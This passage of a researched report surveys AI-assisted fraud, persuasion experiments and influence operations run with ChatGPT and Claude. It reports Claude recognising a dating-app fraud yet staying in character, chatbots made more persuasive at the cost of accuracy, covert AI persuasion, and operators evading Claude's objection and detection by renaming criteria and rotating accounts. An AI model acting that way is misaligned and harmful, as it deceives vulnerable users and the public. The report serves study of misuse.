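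Claude was unlikely to recognise the fraud from any single conversation, because the studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing or companion app. In a few of the sampled exchanges, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning but stayed in character. Some of these exchanges involved users who had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress.

### North Korea's remote workers

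North Korea has long placed IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities to evade sanctions and earn money for its weapons programmes. The employers get real work, but they unknowingly pay a sanctioned government and may give its agents access to their networks. According to Anthropic, these workers used to need years of training at elite universities, which limited how many the regime could place.

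The operatives in its investigation used Claude at every stage. It helped them invent careers, tailor applications and prepare for interviews, and some used it during coding tests. Once hired, they relied on it to write code, reply to colleagues and understand office small talk. About 80% of their use was consistent with already having a job and only 10% was interview preparation, so they used it mainly to do the work that kept them employed.

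Anthropic concluded that they could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without help. Chat records are imperfect evidence for this, since a capable programmer may also hand everything to a model. But some questions in the company's reconstructed examples, such as how to use Outlook or how to check whether a programming language is installed, are hard to explain otherwise.

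It is less clear how much the scheme has grown as a result. Anthropic thinks each operative can now probably hold several jobs at once, but it gives no figures for additional jobs or earnings. The often-quoted estimate of hundreds of millions of dollars a year covers the whole scheme, which was profitable before these models existed.

### Cloned voices and faces

The most famous AI fraud may not have needed a language model. In early 2024, according to Hong Kong police, an employee of the British engineering firm Arup received a message, supposedly from its chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. The employee was suspicious at first, but then joined a video call in which the officer and several colleagues were all fakes. The employee then made 15 transfers worth about HK$200 million ($25 million).

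The tools that imitate a face or voice are different from those that write text. A language model can write the script, or run a whole phone call when connected to a synthetic voice, as in the phishing experiment by Figueiredo and colleagues. But a criminal who has cloned a voice can also type the script themselves.

These frauds are still a small part of the official figures. The FBI found that Americans reported losing just over $5 million in 2025 to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Losses from business email compromise involving AI came to $30 million, and one more case the size of Arup's would have nearly doubled that. With totals this small, one or two large thefts may account for a change from one year to the next.

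### Faster criminals or new ones?

OpenAI and Anthropic have drawn different lessons from their cases. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) argues that most scammers fit AI into their existing methods, and that every operation the company banned that year used AI mainly to save time or reach more people. In one, targets joined a WhatsApp group in which half a dozen "investors" discussed their profits. The scammers had written all the parts in Chinese and used the model to translate them in a single block, which made an old confidence trick easier to perform in English. Anthropic's 2025 report puts more emphasis on criminals doing things they previously lacked the skill to do.

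Research on criminal forums mostly supports OpenAI's view. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts and messages from the cybercrime underground. It found little evidence that AI was helping unskilled people get past technical barriers. Beginners got more use out of ready-made scripts, and AI coding tools mostly helped people who were already skilled. AI's main effects were in activities that criminals had already automated heavily, such as running social media bots, and in some romance scams.

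*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about fraud discussions on Dread, a dark-web forum. It divides fraud into six stages and finds that most talk of AI concerns capabilities, such as tools. The two stages in which criminals carry out the fraud and extract the money contained only 8 AI events out of more than 1,000. AI first came up in one of these stages 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and in the other after 27 months.

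Neither study settles the question, because forum posts record what criminals discuss, and people may stop mentioning a tool once it becomes routine. On Dread, posts about AI in the capability stage drew no more engagement than other posts, which suggests this has already happened there. Hughes and colleagues also deliberately excluded organised crime groups and governments, which leaves out the scam compounds and North Korea, where the companies found some of the heaviest use.

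The two views are easier to reconcile when we consider which skill the model replaces. Romance-baiting gangs had largely worked out how to use unskilled workers before they had models. Gressel and colleagues describe playbooks, ready-made scripts and formal training that let people with no experience start quickly. One trafficked worker recalled that "we just had to copy and paste". A model mostly helps these gangs work faster and in more languages. A script is far less useful to someone pretending to be a software engineer, because the employer sets new problems every day. A model can replace years of education in that kind of fraud, which is where Anthropic's claim about unskilled people is strongest.

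So the evidence favours OpenAI's reading for most fraud and Anthropic's for jobs that require technical work. The dating apps fit neither description well, because the studio's developers were skilled and the model replaced the many people they would otherwise have paid to chat.

That kind of replacement still seems uncommon. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably based around the Cambodian city of Poipet, that ran romance, investment, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time. The network used ChatGPT to create personas, translate conversations, forge documents and keep records of workers' debts and fines. Some conversations referred to escape attempts. Yet the network was still recruiting people to chat with victims, and its advertisements for "chatter" jobs promised flights, meals, accommodation and visas.

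## Can a language model change what people believe?

Unlike a scammer, who needs one person to pay, a propagandist has to change many people's minds or get them to act. Experiments show that language models can change people's opinions in direct conversation. A chat of about nine minutes with a model arguing for one side of a political issue moves people's opinions towards that side by around 10 points on a 100-point scale. But in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot that slipped its arguments into ordinary use moved opinions by only about 1 point.

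### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, people rate how much they agree with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assign them to two groups. The treatment group reads a persuasive message or talks to a model instructed to argue for the statement, while the control group does something unrelated. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a difference in their final ratings that is too large to be chance must come from the persuasion. If the treatment group ends at 58 and the control group at 48, the effect is 10 points. Some researchers ask again weeks later to see how much of the effect lasts.

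An effect of 10 points is an average, so everyone may have moved a little, or a few people a lot. It doesn't mean that 10% of people switched sides, because someone who goes from 95 to 85 still agrees. Some researchers therefore report the share of people who agree, which is a different measure but is also given in percentage points.

Most of these experiments test open persuasion, in which people can see that someone is arguing with them. Manipulation changes a belief or choice by bypassing the person's awareness or reasoning, though researchers disagree about the boundary between the two.

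### Propaganda articles

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) compared articles written by GPT-3 with real propaganda. They took six articles, each on a different topic, from covert campaigns that originated in Iran or Russia. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two from the original and three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style, then had it write three new articles. In December 2021 they asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with the articles' main claims, for example that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border. Each person read articles on two of the topics and answered for the other four without reading about them.

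| What people read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| Real propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, all 18 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, after a person removed two articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, with prompts improved by a fluent English speaker | 46.4% |
| GPT-3, with improved prompts and only the best article on each topic | 52.7% |

GPT-3's articles raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points without human help, compared with 23 points for real propaganda. With the two bad articles removed, the increase was 21.2 points, and the remaining gap could easily be due to chance. The last row overstates how well GPT-3 would work for a propagandist, because the researchers picked the best articles using survey results that a propagandist would not have.

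These effects are large, but many of the claims were obscure, and people answered right after reading an article that made the claim. Some may have been repeating what they had just read rather than stating a belief they would keep. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 people in which messages from openly available models also shifted attitudes on better-known issues, including an assault weapons ban and a carbon tax.

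DC Weekly, a Russian-backed propaganda site, switched to AI. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) showed people the site's articles about the war in Ukraine from before and after the switch. Dolan (2025) reported in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* that the site published much more after the switch and that its articles were no less credible or persuasive.

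### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

Unlike an article, a chatbot can answer a reader's objections. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger study of such conversations than any before it. Between December 2024 and May 2025, British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The study collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were then among the best. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven.

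A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them by about 3 points more. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but its experiments were smaller, and a difference of 3 points is hard to detect without a very large sample.

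Hackenburg and colleagues then looked at what makes some chatbots more persuasive than others:

| Change | Average gain, in points | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained differently | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| A system trained to choose persuasive replies (open-weight Llama models) | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
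| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The first two rows are examples of post-training, everything a developer does to a model after it has learned to predict text. Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. The instruction to use facts raised it by 27%.

To make the chatbot more persuasive, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. Training models only to imitate the most persuasive conversations did not help.

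With this system, a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This matters for misuse because no company can monitor an open-weight model. But the method would be harder for a propagandist to copy than this suggests, because the part that chose the replies was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service. They trained it on tens of thousands of conversations that they had paid people to have.

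Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same post-training, but persuasiveness did not reliably increase with size among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways. For example, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, both thought to be considerably larger.

Personalisation mattered even less. The researchers gave models people's initial opinions and the reasons behind them, and in some experiments also facts such as age, education and party. No method added more than 1 point. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, point out that tailoring relies on the disputed assumption that different groups respond differently to the same message. If most people find the same arguments convincing, tailoring has little effect. The forecasters who wrote about AI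 propaganda in 2023 left open whether tailored disinformation would be worth the effort. On this evidence, tailoring would add little to a good general argument.

This is compatible with the phishing experiments, in which tailored emails got more clicks than generic ones. An email about someone's own research seems more likely to be genuine and gives them a reason to open the link, whereas knowing someone's age and party does not make an argument about housing policy any better.

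### Many claims, some of them false

Hackenburg and colleagues think chatbots persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information. They randomly assigned the models strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, or drawing out the person's views before arguing. Telling them to use facts and evidence worked best. Moral appeals and drawing people out did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

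The researchers also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between all the versions they tested.

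This suggests, but does not prove, that the claims caused the persuasion. The researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, and an instruction to use evidence also changes a model's tone and the length of its replies. The correlation between claims and persuasion across strategies was 0.77, but its 95% interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99, so the true relationship could be anywhere from weak to nearly perfect.

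The extra claims were also less accurate. Overall, an AI fact-checker that agreed well with professional fact-checkers rated 81% of claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to use facts. The system that chose persuasive replies also made the Llama models slightly less accurate. Conversations with the combination of model, training and instructions expected to be most persuasive had an average effect of 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. About 30% of the claims in these conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

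The evidence suggests that falsehoods aren't what makes these chatbots persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News for *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. When the team told one model to make things up, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use real information. This was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the experiments, chatbots that made more false claims were not more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The false claims probably appear because a model that has to keep producing facts runs out of accurate ones.

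Tests of newer models make the role of information less certain. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested the same instruction in two experiments with 19,145 people and found that it didn't make the models more persuasive overall. It seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5, which raised the share of people on its side by 20.3 points with the instruction and 17.4 without it. But it nearly halved the effect of GPT-5, from 20.4 points to 11.0.

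The researchers also had a model rate the arguments in 4,790 conversations. Opinions shifted more in conversations where the chatbot urged people to do something, such as call their state representative, but not in those where it gave more sources and numbers. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may be more likely to suggest a phone call to someone who is already changing their mind. Still, giving people lots of facts now seems to work for some models and not others.

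### Voters in an election

Most people have thought more about who should be president than about a typical policy issue. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could change voters' minds about candidates. Before the 2024 American election, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The team ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs.

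*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, one of the larger results in the presidential race. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports an average effect in that race of around 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, about a third of which remained a month later. The chatbots had more success with people who opposed their candidate than with people who already supported that candidate, and discussing policy worked better than discussing personality. On a psychedelics proposal, the effect was more than 10 points.

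The chatbots changed opinions much less on the presidential race than on the less familiar psychedelics proposal, which fits a common finding that political opinions are easier to change when people haven't settled them. One objection to these experiments is that participants hear only one side. American voters had already heard months of arguments for both candidates, and the chatbots still shifted their opinions, though by less. None of the experiments had a second chatbot argue back.

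A shift of 3 points on a preference scale does not mean that 3% of votes changed, so the chatbots' effects can look larger than they are when compared with those of political advertising, which Vargiu and Nai estimate changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. A referee of an earlier version of the study, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, pointed out that someone who moves from 100 to 98 has barely changed their preference, and asked how many people had crossed the midpoint. Another referee noted that the researchers had not measured behavior, and that people willing to chat with an AI might be unusually open to its arguments.

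The chatbots had instructions to stick to the facts, and most of their claims were accurate. In all three countries, though, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones.

### Correcting false beliefs

The same ability can also make people's beliefs more accurate. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, then had GPT-4 argue against it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials of this kind, which found an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary, which lets researchers compare studies that use different scales.

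Strikingly, evidence changed the minds of people often thought to be immune to it. But the person running the model decides which way it argues, and that is what matters for misuse. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested both directions in a single experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*.

### Are models more persuasive than people?

Liu and colleagues gave people a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, and paid them for correct ones. Some took the quiz alone. The others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. The others did better or worse depending on who was persuading them:

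| Persuader | Score when arguing for the right answer | Score when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude was therefore better than people at both helping and misleading. But its advantage shrank during the quiz, from about 13 points on the first question to about 4 on the last. Most of the decline came on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. After people had confidently rejected one of its false answers, they followed its advice 61% of the time, down from 73%. People who had caught a human persuader in this way trusted that persuader about as much as before.

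The human persuaders had an incentive to persuade, but they were ordinary online workers and wrote only about 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. A professional salesperson might have done better. The advantage over humans also depended on the model. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 showed no significant overall difference from the human persuaders in the first experiment, though it was better at deceiving people.

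Other comparisons give mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined the available studies and found that models and humans differed in persuasiveness by only 0.02 standard deviations, which is negligible. The results varied widely with the model, the subject and the form of the conversation. The average is not very informative because it mixes older models that wrote a single message with newer ones that could hold a conversation.

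Chen and colleagues compared newer models with real campaign advertisements. On whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower in-state tuition fees at state colleges, a video advertisement raised support by 13.5 points and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average. On the minimum wage, the chatbots moved 13.6% of people to their side, compared with an estimated 5.9% for an advertisement in an earlier study. But the advertisements lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words and could respond to what people said. This shows that a long conversation is more persuasive than a short video, but a human canvasser with the same amount of time would be a fairer comparison.

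### Would people act on what they were told?

People lose nothing by changing an answer in a survey, and some may do it just to please the researchers. This is less of a concern with the quiz, because people lost money when they believed a false claim. But its questions were mostly trivia, which few people have strong feelings about.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to another website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive campaign emails, and they could give up at any point. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. In the first, it also led people to give more of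 a bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition.

In the second experiment, supplying facts was among the most effective strategies for increasing support for a petition, but the least effective of eight for getting people to sign it, at 16.2 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act got more signatures, at 21.2 points, and combining all the strategies got the most, at 23.7.

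The researchers conclude that effects on attitudes and on behaviour are uncorrelated, but their data are too limited to show this. They compared only eight strategies in one experiment and 15 combinations of models and instructions in the other. The correlation across the eight strategies was 0.18, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.6 to 0.8, so the experiment could have been too small to detect a strong relationship.

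Their explanation is still plausible. Opinions changed most among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mostly from people who already did. A propagandist who wants a crowd on the street, as the Internet Research Agency did in Houston, may be able to get one without converting anyone, by finding people who already agree and prompting them to act. But signing a petition is easy, and the experiments do not show that a chatbot could get people to do something that takes an afternoon or carries some risk.

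### Does it matter if people know they are talking to AI?

In many of these experiments, people knew they were talking to a machine. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in the election study also knew that the machine would try to persuade them. A covert propagandist would hide both facts, so the experiments could underestimate the danger.

Concealing that a persuader is an AI may not make it much more persuasive. Liu and colleagues told people only that their partner might be a human or an AI, and they cite a study in Hebrew in which models were as persuasive as humans even when people knew the models were AI. In 2025 Esther Boissin and colleagues found that conversations with a model also reduced conspiracy beliefs when people thought it was a human.

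Hiding the persuader's motive probably matters more. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT try to correct people's misconceptions about economics and found that it was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. A persona with no apparent stake in the argument avoids this problem.

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested such personas on people who did not know they were in an experiment. From late 2024 they used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, among others. Some comments drew on a model's guesses about a user's age, sex and politics, based on their earlier posts.

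The forum's moderators, who had not given permission for the experiment, revealed it in April 2025. Their rules required people to disclose AI-written comments. Users had confided in invented people about painful subjects, and the researchers had not asked for their consent. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers agreed not to publish.

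In a draft, they had reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones. The setting avoids several objections, since nobody paid the users to read the comments or told them that a machine had written them. But the paper never went through review, and people who ask a forum to change their view are an unusual audience. Because the experiment was unethical, researchers are also unlikely to repeat it in the same form.

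### Persuasion in everyday use

Payment is the difference between experiments and ordinary life that is hardest to remove. In most experiments, researchers pay participants to consider a political argument they might otherwise have ignored. Velez and colleagues tried to find out what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They had in mind a company that secretly gives its chatbot a political agenda. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Users noticed at once, but they might miss a subtler agenda.

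The researchers built their own chatbot, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version that argued against their view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and at the end, one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

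| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| The same shift on a 100-point scale | About 1 point | About 12 points |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The hidden persuasion had an effect barely distinguishable from zero. The open conversation had about as much effect as conversations in earlier experiments, so neither the participants nor the topic made persuasion unusually hard.

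One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The researchers had chosen basic income because it relates to work, money and AI, but after five weeks only a third of the group had heard anything about it. They then added an economic news story and suggested topics to the home page, but 40% still never encountered an argument. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations.

Rarity explains at most part of this result. The researchers estimated that hidden persuasion moved the people it reached by only 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth as much as the open conversation did. People whose earlier chats had offered more openings heard more than twice as many arguments but did not change their minds any more than others. A passing remark in a conversation about something else is probably a weak form of persuasion. When basic income came up in one of these conversations,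 the chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

In a separate test, the researchers paid the same people to discuss social media with the chatbot. Some unknowingly got a version that favoured social media, while the others got a balanced one. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later. This suggests hidden persuasion can work if people are already discussing the subject, but they seldom discuss politics with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures that put about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 as being about elections or voting.

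A company could try harder by raising the subject more often or training the model to be persuasive, but it would then be easier to catch. Even users of this restrained version rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it. But these users knew they were in a study and had used the chatbot for only a month, while real users may have trusted theirs for years.

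The experiment is less informative about a propagandist who works through fake accounts. Such a person can start a conversation about politics without waiting for an opening, but lacks a popular chatbot's millions of daily users and must first find strangers willing to talk.

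## What have influence operations done with language models?

Governments, marketing firms and lone operators have used language models to write and translate propaganda, to manage the staff who produce it, and to decide which fake account should comment on which post. Most of the operations that AI companies have exposed reached few real people. The main exceptions already had an audience or placed their articles on news sites that had one.

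### How analysts rate reach

Companies usually rate these operations on the scale Ben Nimmo set out in *The Breakout Scale* (2020). Nimmo argued that investigators can't measure how much an operation is changing people's minds while it is running, because they seldom know what the operators want and many other things affect public opinion. But a message has to reach people before it can change their minds, and investigators can see whether it has spread beyond the community where it started.

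| Category | How far the message has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | 15,000 tweets attacking Polish protesters in 2017, which stopped within hours |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms but no new communities | Spamouflage, a pro-China network whose accounts reacted only to each other |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before news outlets covered it |
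| Four | Mainstream media | A false Iranian story about Qatar's World Cup, which Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians | The musician Roger Waters calling a Syrian rescue group fake |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Russia's 2016 leak of Democratic Party emails, after which the party's chair resigned |

A high category does not mean that an operation worked. Nimmo puts the Houston protests organised by the Internet Research Agency in Category Six because the invitation encouraged people to bring guns. But fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim protesters and about 60 counter-protesters came, and there was no violence.

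### A think tank with borrowed experts

The Russian promoters of the International Burke Institute used ChatGPT to write posts. The institute published a "sovereignty index", which it said measured how independent countries really are and which cast Russia in a favourable light. OpenAI found the operators' posts about the index on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. One operator also wrote German posts attacking Ukraine and the German government for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" (lame duck). Another made logos for a dozen such channels and repeatedly asked for summaries of their activity in Russian.

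The institute's own accounts had few subscribers, while the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 each. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category Three.

OpenAI shared its findings with Meta, which could see the operation's accounts on Facebook and Instagram. According to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), the operators spent about $6,400 on advertising there. About 200 accounts followed their Facebook pages and another 200 followed them on Instagram, so they spent roughly $16 per follower. They also used AI to invent analysts, journalists and former officials, with profile photos and videos of them talking to the camera, and tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on academic websites.

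Other people could check some of this. Jessica Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, notes that the institute listed at least three current or former experts from her organisation, the Council on Foreign Relations, and none of them had heard of it. The institute's website also claimed UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied. The institute rejects the allegations and, according to The Jerusalem Post, told the press that it works in Israel and publishes original research. OpenAI found signs that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute, but could not work out how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

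### Posing as Americans worried about electricity bills

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of users, both probably in China. The first was probably a social media team at a private technology company that worked for provincial governments. Its members posed as ordinary Americans and complained that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills. They used ChatGPT to write the comments and make comic strips, which they posted on X from fake accounts beside links to genuine news stories.

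The team also used ChatGPT for a lot of routine work. They asked it for code to log in to several platforms automatically, and had it clean up lists of usernames for spreadsheets and polish internal reports. One of these reports explained how to build believable Facebook personas, keep backup accounts and avoid behaviour that would reveal the accounts were working together.

The second group used language typical of China's public security system and called its accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for paid or coordinated commenters. It asked for cartoons about American tariffs that showed Donald Trump but never Xi Jinping. Its X accounts interacted with accounts that falsely claimed hackers had obtained ChatGPT users' data.

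Most of the posts OpenAI found got little or no response, and it rated the activity Category One. OpenAI has an interest in how people see this case, because it needs data centres and the second network attacked it directly. Many Americans sincerely worry about how data centres affect electricity prices, and news of a Chinese campaign could make their concerns look like propaganda. OpenAI acknowledged that the operators were exploiting existing concerns, and it did not find that they had shifted public opinion.

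### Status reports from China

In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. She had criticised China's human rights record in Inner Mongolia. The plan included hostile comments, complaints to politicians from invented foreign residents, and posts stirring up anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused to help. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on the same campaign, so the campaign had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

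The status report mentioned a hashtag that roughly means "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators found it on X, YouTube, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, in posts that OpenAI's models did not appear to have written. No video they found had more than four views, and the most popular Pixiv image had 108. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

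The user called this work "cyber special operations" and regularly asked ChatGPT to edit reports about it. According to one report, 300 people were doing it in the user's province. Other reports described experiments with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen. One unit reported more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3%) received more than 300 shares or comments.

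Harassing individual dissidents may have done more damage. The reports described spreading a fake obituary and gravestone photos of the dissident Jie Lijian, posing as American immigration officials to threaten another dissident, and filing thousands of false complaints against Hui Bo, a critic on X. Investigators could confirm parts of this. Voice of America had reported the false rumours of Jie's death in 2023, and X had restricted Hui's account, though OpenAI couldn't establish why. Status reports to superiors are poor evidence of a campaign's success, since the people writing them have strong reasons to exaggerate.

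OpenAI did not give this operation a Breakout rating. The scale would not suit it well, because a campaign to frighten one person into silence only has to reach that person.

### Deciding which account should comment

In the cases above, people decided what to post and where. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an operation that handed some of these decisions to a model. A commercial operator ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries, none of them the United States. It worked roughly as follows:

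1. The operator gave each account a persona with its own political views.
2. When a real user posted something, Claude decided whether the persona should like it, share it, comment on it or ignore it, based on what the client wanted.
3. If the persona was to comment, Claude wrote the comment in the appropriate language.
4. Claude also wrote instructions for image generators and judged the pictures that came back.

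The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones. None of their posts went viral, but the operator seems to have cared more about building long-term relationships and promoting moderate-sounding opinions. The clients' messages resembled those of state campaigns, though Anthropic could not confirm that any government was involved.

Anthropic published this case in April 2025, well before the others described here, and more than a year later the Burke Institute's promoters still mainly wanted posts. Uses beyond writing have become much more common, but operators have not all moved together from writing posts to automating whole campaigns.

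### Contracts, software and impersonation

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers nine influence operations, and in most of them Claude did much more than write posts. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write the day's pro-Russian and anti-French stories for Radio Lengo Songo, a station founded by the Russian mercenary company Wagner. Claude also drafted employment contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and recommended which staff to keep or dismiss after the operator scored their articles. When Claude objected to scoring journalists on their politics, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and continued.

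Others used Claude to build software. An Istanbul technology company made a platform for influencing Malaysian elections. The platform managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X and used census and voter data to profile all 222 constituencies. Customers could set how many artificial views a politician's account should receive, and one request in support of the prime minister was for a million views.

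In Bangladesh, one person wrote a program called "fake_news_3.py", which prompted Claude to write 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. The stories supported the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024, and the operator wanted them simple enough for villagers to understand. A second program could schedule the finished videos on YouTube a month ahead. The operator produced at least 300 false stories this way, switching between 29 Claude accounts to avoid detection.

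The most intimate case involved people linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group. They had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, then imitate him in live conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that they were talking to an AI-assisted account. This operation was closer to the romance scams described earlier than to mass propaganda. The operators also compiled profiles of people inside Iran, including their arrest histories, which could put those people in danger if someone stole the profiles.

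Even in these operations, people usually chose the message. In Kenya, an operator supplied the talking points and hashtags, and Claude turned them into batches of 50 tweets that looked like spontaneous public opinion. The operator used the same method to advertise shops.

### Who found an audience?

Anthropic rated eight of its nine cases on the Breakout Scale:

| Operation | Likely actor | Where it appeared | Category |
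|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets praising Kenya's energy minister | A local operator | X | One |
| About 70 fake news sites in some 20 languages | A French advertising company | The sites and X | Two |
| Malaysian election platform | An Istanbul technology company | X, YouTube and a fake news site | Two |
| Impersonation and propaganda aimed at Iranians | People linked to the MEK | The group's own television and radio, and social media | Two |
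| Iranian state propaganda | Three state institutions | Iranian messaging apps and foreign social media | Three |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | One person | Facebook, YouTube and TikTok | Three |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Officials of the United Arab Emirates | Several social media platforms | Three |
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | A Russian state-directed operator | FM radio, Telegram and local news outlets | Four |
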